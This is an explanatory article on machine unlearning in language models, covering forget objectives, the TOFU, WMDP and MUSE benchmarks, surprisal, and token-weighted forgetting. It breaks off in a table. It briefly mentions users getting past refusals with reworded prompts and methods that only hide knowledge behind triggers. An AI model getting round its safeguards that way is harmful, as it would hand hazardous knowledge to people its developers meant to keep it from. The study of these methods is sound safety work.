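# Which tokens carry dangerous knowledge, and what remains after a language model is made to forget them

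## How a language model is made to forget

Machine unlearning is the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In a large language model, that knowledge might be a private person's details, the text of a copyrighted book, or technical information that could help someone build a weapon. To keep models from giving out dangerous information, developers also train them to refuse harmful requests, but users get round refusals with specially worded prompts. Developers can also filter the information out of the training text, but this does nothing for a model that already exists. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argued that unlearning offers stronger safety, because a model that lacks the knowledge cannot supply it even to a user who has got past the refusals.

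Researchers disagree about whether current methods actually remove knowledge from a model. Part of the difficulty is that a text about a dangerous subject consists mostly of ordinary words, and the standard methods treat every word in it the same way.

### Tokens and the training loss

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For example, the sentence "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction" describes an invented author. After "the genre of", a model that has learned about her gives "Historical" a high probability, while one without that information spreads its probability over romance, fantasy, crime and other genres.

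The probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and this sum is the loss that training tries to lower:

$$-\log p_\theta(x) = \sum_{t} -\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. Each term is the surprisal of one token. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, and one that it gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

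Gradient descent trains a model by making many small changes to its weights, each in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss is a sum over tokens, so each change is also a sum, with one contribution from every token in the text. A researcher can make some tokens count for more than others by multiplying their terms in the loss by larger numbers.

### The unlearning objective

Unlearning usually starts from two collections of text. The forget set holds the content to remove, and the retain set holds text on which the model should stay as good as before. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, write the standard objective as

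$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\ell_f(\theta)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[\ell_r(\theta)\right]$$

The first term, the average forget loss over the forget set $D_f$, falls as the model gets worse at the unwanted content. The second, the average retain loss over the retain set $D_r$, rises if the model gets worse at everything else, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The retain loss is often the ordinary training loss or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have drifted from those of the original model.

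The two terms conflict because forget texts and retain texts are in the same language. Lowering the probability of a forget text also lowers the probability of grammar that the retain texts use.

### Three standard methods

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set. Each step changes the weights to raise the loss on the forget texts, which should undo what the model learned when training lowered that loss. But the loss has no upper limit, so nothing stops the process. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) showed with a simple classifier that examples the model has already forgotten keep changing the weights about as much as before. The paper calls the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model drifts far from its starting point, loses its general ability and outputs gibberish. In the paper's smallest test, forgetting was best after six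 steps and then deteriorated drastically, so a user of the method has to guess when to stop. However, *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly than NPO, the method Zhang and colleagues proposed in its place.

NPO, short for negative preference optimization, adds a brake. It borrows from a technique that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and keeps only the rejected ones, which here are the answers in the forget set. For a question $x$ with an unwanted answer $y$, the loss is

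$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model and $\beta$ is a constant. Each step then equals the gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight, $2p_\theta^\beta/(p_\theta^\beta+p_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$. At the start the two probabilities are equal and the weight is 1. With $\beta=1$, once the answer has become a hundred times less likely than it was, the weight is about 0.02 and the pushing nearly stops. In the simple case that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the weights drift in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to its logarithm under NPO. The brake slows the damage without preventing it. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, ran NPO without a retain term on news articles and on novels, and both times the model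 lost all its measured ability on the retain set.

NPO does much better with a retain term. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2, the model kept more of its general ability, as expected, but it also forgot better. Raising the weight to 5 made forgetting worse again. They conjecture that the retain term preserves sentence patterns while the NPO term removes specific facts, so the model still answers fluently but with the wrong names. NPO itself does not distinguish facts from sentence patterns, because the weight that slows its updates is the same for every token in an answer.

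RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works at a different place. NPO acts on the probabilities that come out of the model, whereas RMU, as *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains, acts on hidden representations, the lists of numbers into which each layer of the network turns the text. RMU picts one layer, chooses a random direction $u$ and a size $c$, and trains the model to minimise

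$$\alpha_f\,\lVert h_\theta(x_f)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha_r\,\lVert h_\theta(x_r)-h_{\text{ref}}(x_r)\rVert^2$$

The first part pushes the representation $h$ of every forget-set token towards the same meaningless point. The second keeps the representations of retain texts close to those in the original model, and the two constants $\alpha$ balance the parts. Li and colleagues introduced the method as CUT, which steered along directions computed from keywords. Later papers use a random direction instead. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) showed that steering the forget-set representations this way lowers the model's confidence in its next token, so that it gives wrong or nonsensical answers.

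RMU's damage falls mostly on neighbouring subjects. With CUT, Li and colleagues preserved a model's knowledge of college biology and college computer science, but the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which a student or a defender might want. The damage can also affect answers to unrelated questions. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, replaced one wrong option in harmless exam questions with a common term from the forget set. Relative to the original model, accuracy fell by a rate of 19.0 for RMU and 50.9 for NPO with a KL retain term.

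### Four benchmarks

Researchers compare these methods on many shared benchmarks. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) describes the field as fragmented and brings the common benchmarks into one framework, with eight methods and ten metrics. Four of the benchmarks matter most here.

In *TOFU* (the Task of Fictitious Unlearning), Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, 4,000 pairs in all. They train a model on all the pairs and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the authors appear nowhere else, the model can only have learned about them from these pairs, and the experimenters can use little compute to train a second model that never saw the authors to be forgotten. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning algorithms.

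TOFU has two scores. Model utility averages nine measurements on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts, in a way that keeps the score low if any one of them is low. Forget quality starts from a truth ratio, which compares the probability of wrong answers ("Romance") with that of a reworded right one ("Historical Fiction"). A statistical test then compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the model that never saw the forget set, and the score is the test's p-value. A p-value above 0.05 is usually taken to mean that the test cannot tell the two models apart, which is weaker than showing that they are the same. Pal and colleagues add that p-values above 0.1 hardly separate good methods from better ones. Still, in 2024, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues first tried scored above 0.05 when the model had to forget only two authors.

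The public set of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions about real hazards in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). Experts wrote the questions to be closely related to dangerous knowledge without containing it, and the developers removed sensitive items before release. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. A successful method lowers the model's score to about that level without changing its score on MMLU, a broad academic exam. Li and colleagues used CUT to lower Zephyr-7B's score from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions. Its MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 57.0%.

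A low WMDP score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge it would need to help with an attack, but a high score does not prove that the model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a plan. The target score of 25%, which is what guessing would produce, may also be too low. A model that had never read the hazardous texts might still score higher by using ordinary biology to rule out options, so a score of 25% could mean that the method removed more than it should have.

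RWKU, the Real-World Knowledge Unlearning benchmark, tests whether a model can be made to forget 200 famous people. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) supply no forget set or retain set, arguing that a developer seldom knows which training texts taught the model about a person. They suggest having the model write its own forget set. The benchmark has 13,131 probes of the targeted knowledge and 11,379 probes about closely related people and things. The targeted probes include fill-in-the-blank items and direct questions, but more than half use adversarial wording. Targeted questions were kept only if an existing model had answered them correctly. Scores on both groups measure how much of the correct answer appears in the model's reply. A good result is a low score on the targeted probes and an unchanged score on the related ones, which would show that the method distinguished the target from related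 subjects.

MUSE tests unlearning on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, using six criteria. Three reflect what the data's owner wants: the model should not reproduce the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. The other three reflect the developer's wish for a model that keeps its abilities, copes with large forget sets, and handles successive removal requests. For each corpus, MUSE also trains a model without the forget set. A good score is close to that model's, not zero.

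### Suppression and removal

The ideal reference for unlearning is a model trained without the forget set, because it cannot retain traces of data it never saw. Unlearning is therefore usually defined as successful if the unlearned model behaves like this retrained model on every measure. Retraining a full-sized language model takes too much compute, which is why approximate methods exist. It is practical in TOFU and MUSE because the experimenters add the knowledge themselves in a short final round of training.

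The news results in MUSE show why the reference matters. All scores run from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with the correct text. The retain term here is ordinary training on the retain set.

| Model | Reproduces forget texts | Answers questions on forget texts | Answers questions on retain texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
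| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with retain term | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |

The retrained model scores 33.1 on questions about articles it never read, because some answers are guessable and some words overlap by chance. Zeros are therefore a sign of breakage. They can also reveal the attempted removal, because an observer can infer it when a text has become far less likely than unseen text of the same kind. Lee and colleagues call this over-unlearning. The last row shows a different failure. NPO with a retain term almost stopped the model from reproducing the articles, but the model still answered questions about them nearly as well as the original did. A test for copied text alone would have missed this remaining knowledge.

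That row shows suppression, where a model no longer outputs a fact but still contains it. Removal means the knowledge is gone and no method can extract it. If a model answers "I don't know", the fact is at least suppressed, but the answer alone doesn't show whether it has been removed. Maini and colleagues describe a subtler version of suppression, an "illusion of forgetting", where the model's top answer is now wrong but the right one is as probable as before.

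The evidence is mixed on whether the standard methods remove knowledge or only hide it. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answers to WMDP questions from the hidden representations of models unlearned with CUT, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. They took this to mean that the method does more than mask the knowledge. However, the knowledge could still be stored in a form that a simple classifier can't read. Dang, Hoang and colleagues argue that current methods, including RMU, hide knowledge rather than erase it, by teaching the model to treat forget-set terms as a trigger for misdirected output. Their experiment with the stray term fits this account well, but it shows only that the trigger exists and leaves open whether the knowledge survives. Harder tests rephrase the question, or train the model further and check whether the knowledge returns.

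In their standard form, all three methods apply the forget loss to every token in the forget set. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) argue in *Learning What to Forget* that many of those tokens have nothing to do with the target knowledge. In the sentence about Carmen Montenegro, "Historical Fiction" is knowledge-bearing. The words "writes in the genre of" are structural, and a model that had never heard of her would readily produce them. Penalising them removes no fact and risks harming the model's command of English. Wu and Zhou (2026) make a similar argument about the gradient in *Unlearning What Matters*, where they say that only a few tokens carry the signal and structural tokens add noise to each step. Both papers propose weighting the tokens, an approach known as token-targeted unlearning. This raises the questions of which tokens the forget loss should target and what knowledge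 remains in the model afterwards.

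## What surprisal and entropy say about a token

A method that targets particular tokens with the forget loss needs a way to find them. Surprisal is an obvious candidate because the training loss already contains it for every token. The measure is much older than language models, and most of the evidence about it comes from studies of people reading.

### The two measures

In bits, the surprisal of the token at position $t$ is

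$$s(x_t) = -\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits, and one with a probability of 1 has 0 bits. Training losses usually use natural logarithms, whose unit, the nat, equals about 1.44 bits.

Entropy is the average surprisal over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability:

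$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log_2 p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, and it does not depend on which token comes next. Surprisal does depend on that token, and is high when the model gave it a low probability. If a model gives eight literary genres a probability of 1/8 each, the entropy is 3 bits, and whichever genre follows has a surprisal of 3 bits. If the model instead gives "Romance" 0.9 and "Historical" 0.1, the entropy falls to about 0.5 bits, but "Historical" has a surprisal of 3.3 bits if it comes next.

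### From Shannon to reading times

Claude Shannon introduced information theory in 1948 to measure how much a receiver learns from a message. *Causality and signalling of garden-path sentences* (2024) explains that the less predictable a word is, the more it adds to what a reader already has. Information in this sense depends on the receiver's expectations, not on whether the message is true, useful or dangerous.

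Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, adopted surprisal to explain why some words are harder to read than others. Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, proposed that a word's difficulty is proportional to its surprisal. One test case was "the horse raced past the barn fell", where most readers take "raced" as the main verb and stumble at "fell". Hale wrote a small grammar, estimated its probabilities from 500 newspaper sentences, and used a parser that tracks every analysis compatible with the words so far. The word "fell" rules out the likelier analysis, and its surprisal was 5.9 bits, compared with 1 bit or less for every earlier word. Hale ran no new reading experiment, but the predictions matched difficulties that other researchers had already documented.

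Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, supplied a reason for the link. Suppose that after $k$ words a reader holds several interpretations $T$ of the sentence, each with a probability $P_k(T)$. The next word $w_{k+1}$ eliminates the interpretations that do not fit it and multiplies the probability of each remaining one by the same factor, $1/P_k(w_{k+1})$. The KL divergence between the new beliefs and the old ones is then

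$$D(P_{k+1}\,\|\,P_k) = \sum_T P_{k+1}(T)\log\frac{P_{k+1}(T)}{P_k(T)} = -\log P_k(w_{k+1})$$

So the surprisal of a word equals the size of the change it causes in the reader's beliefs. If a word leaves only one interpretation, to which the reader had given a probability of 0.1, that probability rises to 1 and the change is 3.3 bits. Levy also pointed out that surprisal does not depend on how a probability came about. Two models with quite different grammars predict the same reading difficulty if they give the words the same probabilities. This is a serious limitation for unlearning, because a low surprisal looks the same whether it came from grammar, from a phrase repeated a line earlier, or from a memorised fact.

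Later studies measured how long people look at each word, or how long they wait before pressing a key to see the next one. *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (2024) compared several datasets and language models and found that reading time rises roughly linearly with surprisal. If reading time were linear in probability instead, all words with a probability below about 2% would take nearly the same time to read, but the measured times differ.

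Piantadosi and colleagues (2011) applied the idea to vocabulary instead of reading. They argued that a word's length depends more on how predictable the word usually is in its context than on its frequency. The linguist George Zipf had proposed in the 1930s that frequent words are short, and *Revisiting the Optimality of Word Lengths* (2023) supported his explanation over the newer one. Petrini et al. (2026), in *The optimality of word lengths*, note that the link between length and predictability is weaker than the link between length and frequency, and does not hold in every language tested.

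The evidence that surprisal tracks reading effort is strong, but none of these studies tested whether the surprising words in a text are the ones that state its facts.

### Rarity, surprisal and knowledge

Rare words, surprising words and informative words are not necessarily the same. Corpus frequency is a property of the word alone, and researchers often write it as $-\log p(w)$. Surprisal is $-\log p(w \mid \text{context})$ and changes from one sentence to the next. *OneStop* (2025), a set of eye-movement recordings from 360 readers, provides both quantities and shows that each has its own effect on reading time. The word "shark" has the same corpus frequency wherever it appears, but it is easy to predict after "The coast guard had warned that someone had seen a" and hard to predict after "The zoo keeper explained that the lifespan of a".

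Whether a token carries knowledge depends on what the developer wants to remove, not on how rare or surprising the token is. A typing error is rare and very surprising but carries no knowledge. When an answer repeats an author's unusual surname from the question, the surname is rare but easy to predict, and it adds no new information. In the sentence about Carmen Montenegro, "Historical" is an ordinary English word, but it conveys the fact to be forgotten.

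Surprisal can also be high for something the model knows. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) describes how a model divides the probability of one answer among its written forms, such as "Paris" and "PARIS", so that each form looks less likely than the answer is. Conversely, surprisal can be low for a word the model knows poorly, if the surrounding sentence makes the word easier to predict. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (Bunzeck and Zarrieß, 2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to real words such as "sending" and invented ones such as "monding". The smallest model in Pythia, a family of open language models, gave the real word the higher probability in 66.6% of pairs of common words without context, but in 90.5% when the word stood in a suitable sentence.

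### One fact in two models

The main obstacle to using surprisal for unlearning is that a model easily predicts facts it has memorised. If the forget set is scored by the same model that is about to forget it, a rule that selects the most surprising tokens will miss the facts the model has learned best, which are the most important ones to select.

The same effect appears in research on reading. Larger language models predict text better than smaller ones, but their surprisal matches human reading times less well. Liu and Mei (2026), in *Cognitive Processes of Probabilistic Prediction in Reading*, tested this on two public datasets of 181 and 84 readers. The smallest version of GPT-2 fitted the reading times better than GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 13B or Llama 3 8B. One proposed explanation is that large models have memorised many rare names from their training data and so predict them easily, while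 a person who has never seen those names slows down. Another is that large models are overconfident in general, and flattening their probabilities recovers part of the lost fit. Liu and Mei conclude that both contribute, so low surprisal on a rare name may reflect memorisation but does not prove it.

Comparing two models avoids much of the problem. Suppose a forget set includes a question about where the novelist Ada Quill was born, with the answer "Ada Quill was reportedly born in Trieste." One model has trained on this text and the other has not. The novelist and all the figures below are invented for illustration.

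| Token | Probability: model that knows | Probability: model that does not | Surprisal: model that knows (bits) | Surprisal: model that does not (bits) | Difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Trieste" | 0.98 | 0.0005 | 0.03 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| "in" | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| "Quill", after "Ada" | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| "reportedly" | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
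| A typing error in some other text, new to both models | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 0 |

In the model that has the knowledge, the birthplace "Trieste" has a surprisal of 0.03 bits, so surprisal doesn't distinguish it from the preposition "in" or the repeated surname "Quill". In the model without the knowledge, "Trieste" has a surprisal of 11 bits, but the typing error has a higher one. The difference in surprisal between the two models is largest for "Trieste" and near zero for the other three tokens, so it identifies the token that carries the knowledge better than either model's surprisal alone.

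The difference is still an imperfect marker, as the 6.5 bits for "reportedly" show. The first model has memorised the answer's wording as well as its content, and the difference reflects everything it learned from the text. A typing error in the forget set would stand out for the same reason if the model had memorised it.

The difference can also be small for a real fact. Suppose the forget set says that Quill spoke Italian, and the second model guesses this from her birthplace with a probability of 0.6. Even if the first model gives it a probability of 0.98, the difference is only 0.7 bits. Whether this counts as a miss depends on the aim. Unlearning usually aims to reproduce a model that had never read the text, and that model would make the same guess. A developer who wants the fact to be unavailable altogether would still have to target it.

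Entropy does not remove these difficulties. A model without the knowledge has high entropy before "Trieste", but also before "reportedly" and wherever else the writer had a free choice of words. Entropy is also the same whether the next token is the right town or the wrong one.

### Excess loss

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, built a method for training models more efficiently, based on the difference between two models. They first tracked the loss of individual tokens. They continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-weight model, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text, and after every billion they measured its loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens. The loss started low and stayed low for 51% of these tokens, fell for 26%, stayed high for 11% and rose for 12%.

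The learning was therefore concentrated in about a quarter of the tokens. Lin and colleagues found that most tokens whose loss kept fluctuating came from messy text, including gibberish, custom symbols, timetables and bibliographic references. A rule that selects tokens for high loss would pick up much of this text. But a departure time in a timetable is also a fact, and it looks like noise only because a model can't work it out from the context. A single model's loss can't distinguish such facts from gibberish.

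The method adds a reference model, which Lin and colleagues trained on a smaller, carefully chosen collection of text. The excess loss of a token is the loss of the model in training, $\theta$, minus the loss of the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta(x_t) = \mathcal{L}_\theta(x_t) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(x_t) = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

A token scores near zero when both models predict it equally well or equally badly. A high score means that the reference model can predict the token and the model in training can't yet, so the model in training still has something to learn from it. That model still processes the whole text, but only the top-scoring tokens count towards its loss. Lin and colleagues kept the top 60% for TinyLlama and the top 70% for the larger Mistral-7B.

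Compared with ordinary training on the same corpus, the selection raised average accuracy on a group of mathematics benchmarks from 21.6% to 38.1% for TinyLlama and from 55.8% to 66.2% for Mistral-7B. Most of the selected tokens were closely related to mathematics. Lin and colleagues also tried selecting tokens by the reference model's loss or entropy alone, using a reference model trained only on the web corpus. Average accuracy then rose from 21.5% to 23.9% with loss, to 23.0% with entropy, and to 24.8% when a token had to pass both tests. These much smaller gains fit the view that comparing two models is more informative than using one model's score. However, the experiment does not isolate the cause, because the reference model in the main test had also learned from better data.

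An earlier method, RHO-LOSS, used the same subtraction to choose whole training examples, and *Rho-1* applied it to single tokens. Lin and colleagues tested the token-level version only on models of up to 7 billion weights and suggest that very large models might learn to focus on useful tokens without this method.

In *Rho-1*, the reference model has the wanted knowledge and the model being trained lacks it. Unlearning reverses these roles, since the model to be edited has the knowledge and the reference model should lack it. The useful score is then the loss of the model without the knowledge minus the loss of the model with it, as in the last column of the table above. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) applies the two-model comparison to unlearning in this way.

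The score depends on the quality of the reference model. In their main experiments, Lin and colleagues started both models from the same base, so the differences came mainly from the text each was trained on afterwards. A weaker reference model would also be worse at grammar and general knowledge, so harmless tokens would show a difference too. If the reference model had already learned some of the unwanted content from other sources, the difference on the tokens carrying that content would be hidden. A suitable reference model takes little compute to produce for TOFU's invented authors, but for knowledge scattered through the original training data it would require the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. The compute required is a drawback even outside unlearning. *ssToken* (2025), a later method for choosing training tokens, attributes substantial gains to reference models but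 calls for more practical and flexible approaches.

### Words in pieces

The example treated "Trieste" as a single token, but a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, might split it into "Tri" and "este". Suppose the model without the knowledge gives "Tri" a probability of 0.0006 and then, having seen "Tri", gives "este" 0.85 (these figures are invented too). The surprisals are 10.7 bits and 0.2 bits, so nearly all of the word's 10.9 bits come from the first piece. A method that selects tokens above 2 bits would select "Tri" and miss "este". Subtracting the other model's surprisal would not fix this, because the model with the knowledge has low surprisal on both pieces.

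This may do little harm. If unlearning makes "Tri" very unlikely in this context, the whole word becomes unlikely too, and any model can predict "este" after "Tri". But the first piece is not always the surprising one. GPT-2's tokeniser can split "Predictive" after the "P", which could begin thousands of words, so the next piece holds most of the information that identifies the word. The part of a name that a threshold selects can therefore depend on how the name happens to be spelled. Wan and colleagues deal with this by extending each selection to the neighbouring tokens.

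How a tokeniser splits a word also affects the whole word's surprisal. In an example sentence from *Words, Subwords, and Morphemes* (2023), GPT-2's tokeniser splits "tulips" into "tul" and "ips" but keeps "bulbs" in one piece. A simple model trained on such tokens gave "bulbs" a much higher surprisal than a similar model trained on meaningful parts, which split it into "bulb" and "s". Many tokenisers also attach the space to the front of the next word, so the evidence that one word has ended counts towards the surprisal of the next. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) shows that this assigns surprisal to the wrong words. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) derives a word's probability from its pieces while accounting for where words end.

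Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, object more generally that surprisal has a definite value only once someone has chosen the units of text, and that most researchers accept the units that come with the model. Those units come from a compression method, so their boundaries reflect how often strings of letters occur together rather than grammar or meaning. GPT-2 divides "don't" into "don" and "'t", while a widely used linguistic standard divides it into "do" and "n't". A fixed list of separators can't solve this problem, because a comma belongs inside "1,000" but divides two clauses in "end, he said".

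Their remedy is to choose units that suit the question and then convert the model's probabilities. If $\rho$ is the rule that turns a string of tokens $\sigma$ into a string of units $u$, the probability of $u$ is the sum over all token strings that produce it:

$$p_U(u) = \sum_{\sigma:\,\rho(\sigma)=u} p(\sigma)$$

Kiegeland and colleagues tested whether surprisal, computed over several kinds of text unit, helps predict the eye movements of 46 people reading short Wikipedia excerpts. Surprisal improved the prediction of total reading time for word-like units, but not for single characters. They caution that the sizes of the improvements can't be compared across units, because each kind of unit produces a different set of observations. The experiment therefore doesn't show that words are better than tokens, and the case against tokens depends on the argument about what they represent.

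Kiegeland and colleagues accept tokens as units for studying the model itself. In unlearning, the forget loss has to act on tokens, because they are what the model predicts, but people recognise a fact in a name, a date or a phrase. One compromise is to score each token, combine the scores over the word, and apply the loss to all of the word's tokens. Liu and Mei add up the tokens' surprisals, and found that the sum predicted reading times better than the first token's surprisal alone. Bunzeck and Zarrieß take the average. For "Trieste" the sum is 10.9 bits and the average about 5.5, so with a threshold of 2 bits both would mark the whole word. The two methods can disagree on a long phrase, because many small surprisals can add up to a high sum, while the average can be low even when a single token carries the fact.

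## Scores that pick out the tokens to forget

Researchers have scored the tokens in a forget set by grammar, by labels from a language model, by the probabilities discussed above, and by how much forgetting a token would harm performance on the retain set. The scores are all used in the same loss, which makes them easier to compare.

### The token-weighted loss

Yüce and colleagues write the loss as

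$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,z)=\sum_{x\in D_r}\sum_t \ell_r(x_t\mid x_{<t};\theta)+\sum_{x\in D_f}\sum_t z_{x,t}\,\ell_f(x_t\mid x_{<t};\theta)$$

The first sum is the retain loss. In the second, each forget-set token has its own weight $z_{x,t}$ between 0 and 1. A common choice for the forget loss $\ell_f$ is $\log p$, which falls as the token becomes less likely. If every weight is 1, this gives plain gradient ascent. Ideally the weight would be 1 for knowledge-bearing tokens and 0 for structural ones, but nobody has these weights for a real forget set, so each method uses a score instead. Some scores are masks of 0s and 1s, while others are graded.

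A weight of 0 only stops the forget loss from acting on a token directly. The model uses the same parameters to predict every token, so a change that makes "Trieste" less likely can also affect how well the model predicts "in".

### Grammar and outside labels

One simple score comes from grammar. *UNDIAL* (2024) trains a model to match a copy of its own predictions in which the unwanted tokens are less likely. A variant, FUNDIAL, applies this loss only to nouns and named entities, which it finds with the language-processing software spaCy. The rationale is that names and factual references hold more of the information than words with a mainly grammatical role. The paper acknowledges that deciding which tokens are sensitive can be subjective, and leaves more flexible selection to later work.

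A noun mask selects nouns regardless of context. One TOFU question asks which genre the invented author Aysha Al-Hashim mostly wrote in, and the answer repeats "author" and the name before giving the genre. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) points out that the mask selects these repeated words too. It can also miss facts expressed by verbs or adjectives.

*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to label the words instead. Its first method hides each word of an answer in turn and uses DistilBERT, a small model that fills in blanks, to predict it. The method labels the word general if the prediction is right and unwanted if it is wrong. This is close to a surprisal test with a model that has not been trained on the forget set.

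Their second method is to give ChatGPT the question and the answer and ask for the words that directly answer the question. The instructions exclude words that only provide context, and the author's name unless the question asks for it. Three runs on the questions about two authors gave similar lists. For each pair of runs, 87% to 91% of the words on at least one list were on both.

Unlearning worked better with ChatGPT's labels than with DistilBERT's. However, samples from the Harry Potter novels, at about 175,000 words, were too long for ChatGPT, so Zhou and colleagues labelled them with DistilBERT. Labelling with a large model also raises a privacy problem because, as Yüce and colleagues note, it means handing over the text that someone has asked to have forgotten.

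### Two assistant models

Wan and colleagues compare two assistant models, as the previous section described. In one version, the first assistant trains on the forget and retain sets and the second on the retain set alone. The method selects a token if the two assistants' probabilities for it differ by more than a threshold:

$$|p_1(x_t\mid x_{<t})-p_2(x_t\mid x_{<t})|>\gamma$$

This score is a difference in probability rather than surprisal, which matters for unlikely tokens. If training on the forget set raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.05, its surprisal falls by 9 bits, but its probability rises by only 0.05, so a moderate threshold would exclude it.

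The assistants can be small. Wan and colleagues tried both fine-tuned language models with 7 billion weights and n-gram models, which estimate the next word from how often it follows the previous few. The n-gram version gave the best results overall, and an n-gram assistant takes up only about 20 megabytes of memory. If the developer has both sets of text, using n-gram assistants avoids much of the computation that a reference model requires.

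Selecting tokens helped modestly on the MUSE news articles. Gradient ascent with a retain term reduced the score on retain-set questions from the original model's 0.55 to 0.17, and selecting tokens raised it to 0.20 with n-gram assistants and 0.19 with language models. The score on forget-set questions fell to almost zero, far below the retrained model's 0.33, a sign of damage. On TOFU, selection raised the truth ratio for the retained authors from 0.39 to 0.44 and 0.48.

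### Confidence and its complement

Other scores use only the model that is about to forget. *Weighted gradient ascent* (WGA), from *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, gives each token the weight $p^\alpha$, where $p$ is the model's current probability for it. Setting $\alpha=0$ recovers plain gradient ascent. The weighting is meant to stop the method from pushing down tokens that the model has already forgotten, since these have a low $p$ and so a low weight. At the start of unlearning, WGA gives the most weight to the tokens that the model predicts most confidently, including many grammatical ones, and it was not designed to find tokens that carry knowledge.

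*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports that weighting tokens this way works better than NPO's single weight for a whole answer, but that both approaches still produce spurious unlearning, where the model only appears to forget.

The opposite choice is to weight each token by $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's confidence in it. This importance weight favours tokens that the model predicts with low probability. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025) combines the two weights in SatImp, short for saturation and importance, which gives the most weight to tokens with a moderate loss.

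Koh and colleagues describe the SatImp formula inconsistently. Their table of methods gives the weight as $p^\alpha(1-p^\alpha)$, which is largest at $p=(1/2)^{1/\alpha}$, or 0.87 when $\alpha=5$. But their text places the peak at $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, or 0.83, which is where a different formula, $p^\alpha(1-p)$, is largest.

The original paper describes two separate exponents, $\beta_1$ for saturation and $\beta_2$ for importance, where a larger $\beta_1$ favours the first and a larger $\beta_2$ the second. This description fits

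$$w=p^{\beta_1}(1-p)^{\beta_2}$$

with a peak at $\beta_1/(\beta_1+\beta_2)$. Yüce and colleagues likewise treat SatImp as an importance weight on a loss that already contains a power of $p$. With $\beta_1=5$ and $\beta_2=1$ the peak is at 0.83, so the text in Koh and colleagues appears to be right and the table wrong. The practical difference is small, because under either formula the most heavily weighted tokens are ones that the model already predicts well.

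The invented sentence "Ada Quill was reportedly born in Trieste" shows how the scores behave on a fact the model has memorised. The table reuses the made-up probabilities from the previous section, with an exponent of 5.

| Token | Noun mask | Difference between assistants | $p^5$ | $1-p$ | $p^5(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
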